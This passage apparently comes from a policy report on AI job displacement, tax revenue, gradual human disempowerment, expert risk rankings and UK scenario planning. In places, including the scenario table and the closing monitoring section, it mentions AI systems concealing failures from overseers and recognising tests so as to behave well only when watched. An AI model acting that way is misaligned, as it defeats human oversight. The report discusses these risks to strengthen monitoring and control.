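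He et al. found that reversals stayed flat while AI took over much of the reviewing, which is mildly encouraging. A better test would be to plant the same defects in many teams' work, give AI reviewers to a random half of the teams, and count how many defects each group catches. The test should include AI reviewers built on the same model as the AI that wrote the code, because the two may miss the same defects.

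The law can require a person to stay in charge. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand what the systems can and can't do. Bodkin and colleagues note that the article doesn't clearly specify how much overseers must understand. A company might therefore comply on paper by appointing somebody who nearly always agrees with the AI. In an experiment described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), people saw an algorithm's score before making a decision. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities. The experiment did not test Article 14, but it shows that giving a person the final decision doesn't guarantee independent judgement.

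Bodkin and colleagues propose a stricter duty for AI developers, which they call a comprehension audit. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research, such as a change to how a model is trained, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. A team that failed repeatedly would lose its right to release anything. Nobody has tested these audits, though Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. If only one developer adopted the audits, it would work more slowly than its rivals, which is a reason to make them compulsory.

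The remaining option is fallback capacity, meaning enough trained people to do the work without AI. In the freight example, this could hold the cost of stopping near $20 billion, so the operator could act on a much smaller risk. It is less clear how much practice those people would need. Doctors at the Polish centres did nearly half of their examinations without AI after the tool arrived, but their detection rate still fell. If AI caused the fall, practising without it on some days did not prevent it. A trial could assign doctors different amounts of work without AI, then measure how well they do on the first day after the AI is switched off.

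## How job displacement changes what governments can do

Governments need money to keep trained staff who can take over when AI fails, and to employ inspectors who supervise AI developers. They raise much of this money by taxing wages. If AI displaces many workers, the state may have less to spend just as more people need benefits. The state may also depend less on its citizens, which would weaken their influence over it. But displaced workers can still vote, and a government that fears losing an election over AI has a strong reason to regulate the technology.

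### How much revenue comes from work

*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) compares taxes on labour and capital in the 27 EU countries, using 2023 data. On average, governments took 37.0% of what employers paid for labour and 19.6% of capital income. Employees received about 52% of the value the economy produced, so taxes on their work raised about 19% of that value, while taxes on capital raised about 9%.

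Labour taxes supply about 43% of the revenue from all three taxes when consumption taxes are included as modelled. The true share is probably higher, because the model counts investment as consumption and so overstates consumption tax revenue.

Suppose the labour share falls from 60% to 45%, roughly as in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, while tax rates stay at the EU average. The table shows what the state collects from every €100 of national income.

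| | Labour share 60% | Labour share 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on labour (37.0%) | €22.20 | €16.65 |
| Tax on capital (19.6%) | €7.84 | €10.78 |
| Total | €30.04 | €27.43 |

The state loses €2.61, about 9% of what these two taxes used to raise. The loss is much smaller than the €15 that moves from workers to owners because the state still taxes that income, but at a lower rate.

Benefits could double the gap. If another 8% of workers lost their jobs and the state paid each of them benefits worth half the original average wage, the gap would grow by €2.40.

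Economic growth could offset this loss. If the economy were also 32% larger, as in the extreme scenario, the two taxes would raise about €36, more than before. Growth of about 10% would replace the lost revenue. Revenue would then be lower only as a share of the economy, and whether that matters depends on how fast the state's costs grow.

### Why growth may not balance the budget

Schools and hospitals depend heavily on workers. In Bastani and colleagues' model, automation raises wages, so public services become more expensive compared with other things. In their main scenario, machines take over a further 5% of private-sector tasks and 2.5% of those in public services, and the economy grows by 12%.

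The effect on the budget then depends on how much public services grow. If they grow by 11.3%, as much as people would want at the new prices, the deficit rises by nearly one percentage point of economic output. If they grow by 7.3%, the deficit stays the same. If the government freezes them, the deficit falls by 1.5 points. A government can therefore balance its budget by providing less than people want, which could be hard to defend in a booming economy.

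Almost all of the rise in the deficit comes from income moving from workers to owners of capital, whom the state taxes less. The size of the rise therefore differs a lot between countries. Bastani and colleagues find that deficits in Luxembourg and the Netherlands, where tax rates on labour and capital are closer together, would rise less than a third as much as in Slovakia and Greece.

These results leave out unemployment, because everybody in the model finds work. More spending on benefits would widen the deficit. But if pensions and benefits rise only with prices or wages, they grow more slowly than the economy, and the saving is larger than the rise in the deficit. That would help the treasury at the expense of people who rely on those payments.

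Public finances could suffer more if foreign investors own the new machines. The budget then gets worse even when the government freezes services, because profits sent abroad escape taxes on consumption and possibly on capital. This fits the UK's Transformation Economy scenario, in which two American companies supply nearly all of the leading AI systems.

### Taxing capital or consumption instead

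In the worked example, raising the tax rate on capital from 19.6% to about 24.3% would replace the lost revenue, and owners would still pay a much lower rate than workers. A smaller labour share therefore doesn't have to bankrupt a state. The risk is that owners respond by investing less or moving their profits elsewhere.

Governments could instead tax the remaining work more heavily. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a labour tax can raise as a share of output. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, give the formula as

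$$\frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of income that goes to capital and $\varepsilon$ is how strongly the tax discourages work. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the maximum falls from 46% to 37% of output as the labour share falls from 60% to 45%. But reaching either figure would take a tax rate of around 80%, so governments would run into political limits long before they reached the maximum. The formula matters more for an economy with almost no paid work, where the maximum approaches zero.

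Korinek and Lockwood recommend that governments rely on consumption taxes if AI replaces most workers. A permanent 25% tax on spending has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages combined with a one-time 20% tax on existing wealth, because either way people can buy a fifth less. A consumption tax also applies to owners of capital when they spend, without reducing the return on saving.

Korinek and Lockwood imagine a further stage, in which AI systems use most of the economy's resources for purposes other than human consumption. Governments would then have to tax the systems' capital directly. In a simple version of the problem, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, often estimated at about 4%. This stage is much more speculative than a fall in the labour share to 45%.

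They also separate ordinary returns on capital from rents, which are profits above the minimum an investor would accept. If a company would build a data centre for a 5% return but earns 15% because it has no competitors, the state can tax the extra ten points without stopping the project. In practice the two are hard to tell apart, because a high return may be the reward for a risky investment that succeeded.

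A state could also own part of the AI industry, for example through a sovereign wealth fund, which invests public money. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a proposal for an equity tax that would give the public a stake in AI companies. The state's income would then rise automatically if AI became very profitable. Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, but the company had no input into *Public finance in the age of AI*, according to Brookings' web page for the paper.

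Governments have made large policy changes in response to major economic shifts before. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, lists the welfare state, the modern income tax, estate and wealth taxes, and value added tax as examples. He adds that these responses sometimes came late, which is a problem if displacement is fast.

### The token tax

A token is a small piece of text, often a word or part of one, and AI companies commonly charge customers by the number of tokens their models process. A token tax is a surcharge on that bill. With a 10% tax, a company would owe the government 10 cents for every $1 it charged.

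Irwin and colleagues argue that researchers should study this tax ahead of other options, partly because it raises money where people use AI, so a country with no AI companies of its own could still collect it. To enforce the tax, the cloud companies that run the models would check the number of tokens. If they couldn't verify the number, they would charge a rate based on typical use, and as a last resort they would examine the model's inner workings.

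One weakness of the tax is that it depends on token counts. Models split text differently, and the same sentence can take more tokens in one language than in another, so some speakers could pay more tax for the same service. Irwin and colleagues suggest separate rates for different model families and languages. They leave open how to tax firms that run a model on their own computers, since those firms receive no bill that could be taxed.

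*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) lists further objections by Dave Friedman. A provider can change how it counts tokens without changing the service. The price per token has fallen about 200-fold a year, so a fixed charge per token soon becomes either prohibitive or trivial. A tax on domestic providers also favours foreign ones. The percentage tax that Irwin and colleagues propose avoids the problem of falling prices, and it would cover foreign providers if the government could make them pay.

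A greater limitation is that the tax would apply only to final consumers. Korinek and Lockwood support exempting businesses because taxing what firms use in production makes the economy less efficient. But an insurer that replaced its claims handlers with AI would not pay the token tax, while someone who asked a chatbot for a recipe would.

A token tax might also raise little revenue. In an economy of €1 trillion, the loss in the worked example would be about €26 billion. A 10% token tax would replace that only if consumers spent €260 billion a year directly on AI, more than a quarter of national income. So a token tax could contribute to a wider consumption tax but could hardly replace taxes on wages. The International Monetary Fund and Brookings both prefer broader taxes to one that singles out AI, according to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*. But *Redistributive Policies for the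 Times of Transformative AI* (2026) reports that a tax on AI may work better than one on all capital once office workers are worse off than manual workers.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Even a state that solves its budget problem may come to need its citizens less. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make this part of a larger argument that people could permanently lose influence over society although no AI system ever seized power. It has six premises:

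1. Economies, states and cultures largely give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, but also just by being needed. A government that depends on skilled workers has a reason to build schools.
3. If AI does the work instead, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike achieves little if the employer can replace the strikers with AI.
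4. Society already rewards some harmful behaviour, and AI may be better at earning those rewards. A company that profits from addictive apps could use AI to make them more addictive.
5. The economy, the state and culture affect one another, so problems in one can spread.
6. If all three drift away from what people want, people may lose the power to change course and eventually even to meet their basic needs.

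The second premise is the most important and the hardest to test. Kulveit and colleagues write that the influence people have by being needed is easy to overlook because "we have never seen its absence". They point to past states that extended schooling and political rights when they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. This history doesn't show that the rights would disappear if the need did. People also won rights by organising and arguing for them, and courts and voters may defend those rights for their own sake.

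Kulveit and colleagues apply the argument to states. A state needs people to pay taxes, serve as police and soldiers, and write and apply its laws. A ruler who orders troops to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse. If AI replaced the taxpayers, soldiers and officials, the ruler would lose three reasons to keep people content.

People's loss of influence might look like success at first. Crime could fall and public services improve while elections matter less, because ministers rely on AI for advice that few people can check. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They call it absolute disempowerment when people can no longer secure food, housing or basic freedoms. Relative disempowerment seems much easier to reach, because absolute disempowerment requires people to fail to use their remaining influence before conditions become desperate.

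### How the economy, state and culture could weaken one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections that might let the state correct the economy, and public opinion correct the state, can also spread harm between them. The tobacco industry used its profits for decades to influence both laws and attitudes to smoking. AI companies could similarly spend part of their profits on lobbying for rules that favour automation, which would increase their profits and pay for more lobbying. They could also promote the view that replacing people is normal and desirable, so fewer voters would object.

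Remedies for AI's effects on work and culture can create a new problem by giving the state more power over citizens. If the state taxes AI companies and pays a basic income to people without work, those people depend on the state for income, but the state no longer depends on their taxes. A government could then threaten to cut its opponents' payments. If the state regulates AI-made news and entertainment to protect culture, it gains more power over what citizens read about it.

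This can happen without anyone planning it, because companies want profits, governments want to keep up with rivals, and individuals may prefer an AI companion to a difficult neighbour. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system obey its operator would not be enough to prevent it, because operators would still have reasons to hand more work to AI.

These reinforcing loops are plausible, but *Gradual Disempowerment* does not estimate their strength, so they might be too weak to last. It suggests measuring such effects, for instance by tracking AI's role in lobbying and lawmaking.

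### The comparison with oil states

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from sources such as oil instead of taxes on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite these states as evidence that governments depend less on people they don't need to tax. Oil money also lets rulers buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

Irwin and colleagues go further, claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments have no reason to look after them. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia, a rich country whose government spends heavily on its citizens. Saudi Arabia is a better example of relative disempowerment, since a state can provide generously for people while giving them little say.

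Norway, the usual counter-example, has remained a democracy. Its governments put most of their oil revenue into a fund that invests abroad, and aim to spend only about the fund's expected real return. But Norway already had elections and a capable civil service when it found oil in 1969, so its experience suggests that strong institutions can survive such income, not that a country can easily build them afterwards. Weak institutions may also explain some of the problems people blame on oil in other countries.

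Norway is an imperfect guide to the effects of AI because most Norwegians still work and pay tax on their wages. An oil state also needs human police and soldiers, whom AI might replace. The danger from AI could be greater in these two respects.

A state can easily tax an oil field on land it controls, because the field cannot move abroad. AI companies are harder to tax because they can often shift their profits or computers to another country. The result might be powerful companies and a weak state, rather than the powerful state and weak citizens that the oil comparison predicts.

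The choice of tax could also matter. A state funded by consumption taxes has a reason to keep its citizens well off, because it collects more when they spend more. That reason disappears if the citizens' money comes from the state, since the state would only be taxing its own payments.

### Whether people would resist

Critics of gradual scenarios ask why people would let them happen. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh in her account of cascading harms, describe feedback that worsens the decline but leave out feedback that would slow it. In his view, they treat people as onlookers, although new technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance.

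His examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. He also cites the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on AI. Many of the people AI may displace are skilled professionals, who might organise more effectively than farm workers could.

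Resistance doesn't always succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Irwin and colleagues write that real wages in Britain stagnated from about 1790 to 1830 while output per worker rose, so neither growth nor protest quickly brought workers a share of the gains. Unlike most of those workers, however, people displaced by AI in a democracy can vote.

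Jedlička is also a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice the danger and whether institutions would restrain one another. They answer that AI-assisted surveillance could help a state stop protests early, and that companies would find ways around limits on AI. The disagreement is therefore partly about timing. People who organise while employers and armies still need them can bargain with strikes, taxes and votes, but they may have only votes if they wait until AI has replaced them.

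Researchers also disagree about how much countries will differ. Kulveit and colleagues expect disempowerment to be "global and permanent". Jedlička thinks that the EU's labour protections could soften the shock, while China's government could control both AI and public debate more tightly. Kulveit and colleagues would worry that a country that limits AI falls behind, leaving the strongest economies in countries where people have the least influence. Their prediction is much weaker if a country can limit AI in some jobs without losing much growth or security.

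Jedlička presents his historical cases as aids to thinking and doesn't predict that resistance will win. He accepts that a gradual decline could last a long time before sudden unrest interrupts it. A government that suppressed the unrest might even strengthen the existing order.

### AI as an election issue

Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden political change caused by expectations of advanced AI before the technology arrives. Events in 2026 give this idea some support. AI was already an issue in the US elections in November, although the ADP payroll study had found no widespread displacement by June. Some voters may have been reacting to what they feared AI would do to jobs, but the exit poll described earlier can't separate this from opposition to data centres.

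Warnings about gradual disempowerment may also help to prevent it, because governments may act earlier than Kulveit and colleagues expect if enough voters take the warnings seriously. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* brought the scenario to a general audience in October 2026, with one researcher calling it "a civilization-scale problem".

Public anger about jobs might not lead to better control of AI. Voters might ask for higher benefits, a tax on AI companies or a ban on local data centres, none of which makes an AI system easier to stop. A rule requiring qualified people to remain in certain jobs would do more to improve control, because it could protect both their incomes and the skills they need to notice mistakes.

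People who gain from AI also vote. Jedlička expects workers and businesses that depend on the AI industry to defend it against the people it displaces. A fund that paid every citizen a share of AI profits would reduce hardship, but it could also add to the industry's supporters, because voters would have a reason to oppose any restriction that lowered their payment.

### Whether a poorer state supervises AI less well

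A government that had lost 9% of its revenue could still afford to supervise AI developers. Employing 1,000 specialists at £200,000 a year each would cost £200 million, or 0.02% of the budget of a state that spends £1 trillion a year. The government could also charge the developers a fee, as financial regulators do with banks. Hiring the specialists would be harder than funding them, because AI companies compete for the same people and can pay them more.

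Dependence on AI revenue could be a bigger obstacle than poverty. Suppose the same state gets a fifth of its revenue from AI companies. Shutting them down for six months because of a possible control failure would cost it £100 billion in tax alone. If the failure could do £1 trillion of damage, the lost tax means the failure would have to be ten percentage points more likely to justify a shutdown. A state that replaced wage taxes with taxes on AI profits could therefore have a healthy budget and still be slower to act.

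Norway's approach suggests a partial remedy. When a government restricts AI, its fund loses less if it owns shares in many industries and countries than if it owns only AI companies. Spending only the fund's expected return would also give ministers time to adjust after a shutdown.

Mass unemployment might distract ministers from supervision, or it might give them the public support to confront powerful companies. The fiscal models by Bastani and colleagues and by Korinek and Lockwood cannot show which effect is stronger, because they do not include a regulator. Australia's plan for a regulator followed a data breach, not mass layoffs, so it offers little evidence about the effects of displacement.

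Researchers could learn more from places that lost wage-tax revenue suddenly, for example when a large employer closed. They could compare how often inspectors visited workplaces before and after the loss, and check whether agencies funded by fees cut inspections less than those funded by general taxes. If only the tax-funded agencies cut inspections, charging AI developers fees would be a simple way to protect supervision from a fall in wage-tax revenue. If both kinds of agency did, the cause would more likely be political pressure, and fees would not help.

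## How the links change risk priorities

A government with limited money and staff has to decide which AI risks to tackle first. Ranking them by how likely and how harmful each one is on its own can mislead if the risks affect one another, because a risk that does modest harm directly may do much more by making the others worse.

### A survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) ranks AI risks using a Delphi survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, held in three rounds between September and November 2025. In a Delphi survey, experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers.

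The experts considered 24 risks. For each risk within their expertise, they estimated the probability of five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a worldwide collapse of democracy.

Each risk was rated for two possible futures. In "business as usual", companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

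Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe in the experts' average estimates. Dangerous capabilities, such as an AI system's ability to deceive people or copy itself, had the highest figure, 21.5%. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%:

- dangerous capabilities (12%)
- weapons and cyberattacks (12%)
- environmental harm (12%)
- inequality and unemployment (11%)
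- power centralisation (11%)

The other 19 risks all stayed above 5%. Misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals that conflict with people's, fell from about 17% to 9%. So with mitigations, the experts thought inequality and unemployment more likely than misalignment to cause a catastrophe. But the category of dangerous capabilities also includes some control failures, so this doesn't necessarily mean they put jobs ahead of control in general.

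The percentages also combine very different levels of harm, because the catastrophic category includes both human extinction and much smaller losses. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers each lost a year's pay of $100,000, the loss would count as catastrophic even if the future turned out well for society.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts know about AI risks but have no track record as forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. Even so, they note in MIT's summary of the results, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, that most risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. They add that safeguards on AI models may not be enough where the problem is AI replacing human labour, which may also require labour protections and competition policy.

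### Whether the experts judged the risks together

The experts rated each risk separately, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely several were to happen together. The survey results therefore fit both independent risks and risks that always happen together. For 18 risks that each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but 10% if they all had the same cause and always happened together.

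Different experts also rated different risks. Only 66 claimed expertise in inequality and unemployment, compared with 125 in misalignment and 155 in governance failure. Many of those who rated governance failure therefore did not estimate the harm from inequality and unemployment.

Some links still affected the ratings because they were part of the definitions the experts read. In those definitions, governance failure includes being unable to manage AI risks, and competition makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems. Governance failure and competition do little harm by themselves, so to rate them the experts had to imagine the harm that would follow. The ratings therefore include an unknown amount of indirect harm.

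Several experts described links directly in written comments. One feared that mass job losses would reduce tax receipts and lead to huge deficits and civil unrest. Another worried that society would come to depend so heavily on millions of interacting AI agents that nobody could simply turn them off.

Overreliance on AI ranked 20th for severity but eighth when experts chose the three risks that worried them most. One possible reason is that overreliance does much of its harm by making other failures harder to catch, which experts might overlook when rating it in isolation. Saeri and colleagues suggest other explanations, including that experts could choose top concerns outside their own field.

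### A worked example

The following numbers are invented to show how links can change a ranking. Suppose that the direct harm is 4 units from control failures, 3 from job displacement and 2 from weak governance. Suppose also that:

- each unit of weak governance adds 0.5 units of control failure and 0.5 units of displacement
- each unit of displacement adds 0.5 units of weak governance.

A risk's multiplier is the total harm that results from one unit of it, including the unit itself. If $m_C$, $m_D$ and $m_G$ are the multipliers for control failure, displacement and weak governance, then

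$$m_C = 1$$

$$m_D = 1 + 0.5\,m_G$$

$$m_G = 1 + 0.5\,m_C + 0.5\,m_D$$

Control failure has a multiplier of 1 because it adds to neither of the other two risks in this example. Substituting the first two equations into the third gives $m_G = 2 + 0.25\,m_G$, so $m_G$ is about 2.67 and $m_D$ is about 2.33.

| Risk | Direct harm | Multiplier | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control failure | 4 | 1 | 4 |
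| Job displacement | 3 | 2.33 | 7 |
| Weak governance | 2 | 2.67 | 5.33 |

When the links are included, control failure drops from first to last in the ranking and displacement becomes first. Displacement and weak governance reinforce each other. One unit of displacement adds 0.5 units of weak governance, which in turn adds 0.25 units of displacement. The additions get smaller each time, so the total levels off.

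### How much the ranking depends on the links

Different assumptions about the links give very different totals:

| Assumption | Control failure | Job displacement | Weak governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No links | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| All three links are 0.2 | 4 | 3.88 | 2.92 |
| All three links are 0.5 | 4 | 7 | 5.33 |
| All three links are 0.8 | 4 | 20.33 | 14.44 |
| Links are 0.5, but displacement doesn't weaken governance | 4 | 3 | 4 |
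| Links are 0.5, and each unit of control failure also removes 0.5 units of weak governance | 0 | 6 | 4 |

If all the links are equally strong, displacement overtakes control failure at a strength of about 0.22. Nobody has measured the real links precisely enough to tell whether they are above or below such a threshold.

Job displacement ranks first only because of its effect on governance, and would rank last without that link. The evidence for the link is weak, since even a poorer government could afford AI inspectors.

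In the last row, control failures prompt governments to act. The failures then prevent as much harm as they cause, so stopping them would appear to have no net benefit. This might be roughly true of a minor break-in that leads to a good law. It makes no sense for a failure so severe that no government can respond, so an analyst would need to treat minor and severe failures separately.

A government deciding where to spend money also needs to know how easily each risk can be reduced, which even an accurate total does not measure. Suppose the same budget could prevent either 2 units of control failure or 0.5 units of displacement. With links of 0.5, the first option would avoid 2 units of total harm and the second only about 1.2. The government should then spend the money on control, although displacement has the higher total. Saeri and colleagues did not ask their experts which measures would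 work or what they would cost.

### Objections to counting the links

One objection is that counting links leads to double counting. In the main example, the total of 7 for displacement includes harm that starts with displacement but ends up as a control failure. An analyst could instead count harm by where it ends up, which gives 6.33 for control failure, 5.33 for displacement and 4.67 for weak governance. Both methods add up to 16.33, but control failure ranks last when harm is counted by where it starts and first when it is counted by where it ends up.

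A government trying to prevent harm needs the totals grouped by where harm starts, while a hospital or insurer preparing for harm needs them grouped by where it ends up. Adding the two sets of totals would count the same harm twice. Applying these multipliers to the experts' ratings would also count some harm twice, because the ratings already include some indirect harm.

Critics could also object that looking for links makes every risk seem important. The 24 risks in the survey have 552 possible one-way links, and an analyst could invent a plausible explanation for most of them. If too many links are treated as strong, the ranking won't help readers choose between risks.

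Leaving out the links amounts to assuming that they are all zero, so it doesn't avoid this problem. A more reasonable approach is to include only links supported by some evidence, vary their strength, and check whether the best decision changes. If a government would choose the same measure whether a link's strength is 0.2 or 0.8, it doesn't need to know the exact value.

The most serious objection is that permanent loss of control could outweigh any sum of lesser harms. People can recover from a recession or replace a weak regulator, but they can't undo extinction. If permanent loss of control had a 1% chance of happening and would do 10,000 units of harm, the expected harm would be 100 units, about six times the total in the main example.

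This is a good reason to give loss of control special weight, but the links still matter. If weak governance raised the chance of permanent loss of control from 1% to 1.5%, it would add 50 units of expected harm, far more than in any row of the table. Displacement would also become more important if it raised that chance, and much less important otherwise.

Very little evidence supports the 1% estimate. If the chance were 0.01%, the expected harm would be one unit, and loss of control would no longer dominate. A government could avoid relying on a single calculation by first requiring measures that keep the chance of irreversible harm as low as practical, then using total harm to choose among the remaining measures. It would still have to decide how much to spend on the first step.

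### Whether extreme risks distract from present harms

Some critics argue that warnings about extinction distract people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and job losses. If they are right, giving priority to loss of control could make other risks worse.

*Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments in which 10,800 participants saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophic risks but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms, which remained the greater worry.

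This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of concern to divide between AI risks. It is weaker evidence about governments, which have fixed budgets and limited time in parliament. A minister who worries equally about both kinds of risk might still have time for a bill on only one of them.

Some measures, such as keeping trained staff who can take over from an AI system, help with both kinds of risk.

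### Testing four measures against the UK scenarios

A government can also compare policies without first deciding which risk is worst. In stress-testing, officials imagine carrying out a policy in each of several scenarios and ask where it would work or fail, and who would gain or lose. The Government Office for Science recommends doing this with its five scenarios and suggests prioritizing actions that help in more than one.

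The table applies the method to four measures. Incident reporting is a legal duty to report AI failures. Fallback capacity means having trained staff who can take over from AI. Income support covers people who lose jobs or pay. A broader tax base means relying less on taxes on wages. The judgements are inferences from the scenarios' stories, not results published by the office.

| Measure | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
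|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Few serious failures to report | Misses many users of open models | Supports shared safety standards | Helps with misuse, but not job losses | Misses failures that the AI conceals |
| Fallback capacity | Mostly exists already | Reduces harm from outages and attacks | Helps when workers can't cope without AI | Valuable, but experienced staff are leaving | Most valuable, but very hard to maintain |
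| Income support | Needed in a few trades | Needed mainly by people who move to worse-paid jobs | Little extra needed | Essential, and keeps people spending | Essential |
| Broader tax base | Little need | Some need | Little need while wages grow | Essential, but much of the profit is abroad | Could raise a lot from booming profits |

Incident reporting is cheap but works worst in the two scenarios with the least secure AI. In Open Frontier, people can run a modified model without its developer knowing, so cloud companies and the organisations attacked would also have to report incidents. In Take-Off, each failure looks like an isolated fault. A regulator that collected reports from many companies might notice a pattern that no single company could see, but only if companies reported minor failures too.

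Fallback capacity has some value in all five scenarios, but it is slow to build because a government can't train experienced staff during an outage. If officials waited to build it until they knew Transformation Economy was arriving, firms would already have stopped hiring beginners in many fields. In Take-Off, AI does so much of the work that full fallback would be unrealistic, and the government might have to concentrate on food, water, power and medical care.

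Income support and a broader tax base work best together. In Transformation Economy, income support would add to the deficit without new revenue, and new taxes alone would leave displaced workers poor. Neither policy makes AI systems easier to control, and depending on taxes from AI companies could make them harder to control.

None of the four measures is enough alone. The government could sensibly start now by introducing incident reporting, which is cheap and would produce records that help in judging the other measures, and by rebuilding fallback capacity in essential services. It could also design income support in advance to expand automatically when unemployment rises, which would avoid paying for mass displacement that may never happen.

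### Planning backwards and preparing for shocks

Backcasting starts with the future people want and works backwards to the steps that would lead to it. The Government Office for Science recommends separating steps the UK controls from those it can only influence.

For example, a government might want every major hospital to be able, by the end of 2030, to work safely for a week without AI. Hospitals would need to rehearse a full week in early 2030, so they would need trained staff by 2029. That means funding the posts and starting the training in 2027 or 2028, after finding out how many staff can already work without AI. The government controls the funding but can only influence whether a foreign AI supplier helps with the rehearsal.

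This shows why early action can matter even for a distant problem. But a plan designed to reach one preferred future may fail if the world changes along the way, so officials need to test each step as well as the goal.

The office suggests testing plans against three types of shock: policies that fail, trends that stop, and unexpected events. Suppose a government pays for income support with a tax on AI companies' profits, which it expects to keep growing. Both Slow Burn and Open Frontier include a market correction in 2028. A correction would reduce the tax's revenue just when some of the companies' staff might need support. A broader tax on consumption or on all capital income would spread this risk.

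Incident reporting would miss the most serious failures if nobody could recognise them, even if every company obeyed the law. The office gives a similar example, in which official safety checks fail because nobody can evaluate a general-purpose system for every possible use. A government that took this possibility seriously would pay for independent tests as well as collect companies' reports.

### What to monitor

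The office also advises planners to decide what they would measure to tell which future is arriving. Its stories suggest some possible indicators:

| Indicator | Slow Burn and Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest tasks AI can do alone | Days of human work | A month or more | A month or more | Any length |
| Unemployment | Limited effect overall | Stable | Recession level | Above recession level |
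| AI's effect on economic growth | Small to moderate | Large | Almost none | Very large |
| How often people overrule AI | Regularly | Regularly | Less and less | Almost never |
| Whether developers can check an AI system's reasoning | Varies | Partly | Partly | No |

The length of tasks that AI can complete helps separate the slower futures from the others. The office cites METR's estimate that in February 2026 leading systems could do software tasks of about 12 hours with a 50% success rate. Reaching 160 hours, a working month, would take between three and four more doublings. But success at software tasks does not show that AI can do other work equally well, and a 50% success rate is too low for most employers.

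Hiring of beginners falls in both Slow Burn and Transformation Economy, so a decline would not show that mass displacement was coming. A better sign would be whether experienced workers also lose their jobs and how many of them find new ones. In Transformation Economy and Take-Off, only half of displaced workers find new jobs.

Officials would also need indicators that change before unemployment does. Displacement rises suddenly from 2029 in both of those scenarios, so a government that waited for the unemployment figures might have less than a year to prepare. Surveys of firms' hiring plans and of how much work they let AI do without approval could give more warning.

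The Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios would be especially hard to distinguish using jobs data alone. Economic growth figures would help more than counts of known AI failures, because a low count could mean either that the systems are safe or that they hide their failures.

Independent testers could distinguish these by planting problems in the AI's work and checking whether human reviewers catch them, or by giving a system a chance to break its rules when nobody seems to be watching. A very capable system might recognise such a test and behave well, so a clean result would be reassuring but not conclusive, and much less informative than clear evidence of concealment.

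An indicator is useful only if somebody has to act on it. A government could require in advance that hospitals restore human checks within three months if their staff miss more than one in five planted errors. The threshold would be partly arbitrary, but setting it early would make it harder for ministers or companies to explain away a bad result once they depended on the AI system.
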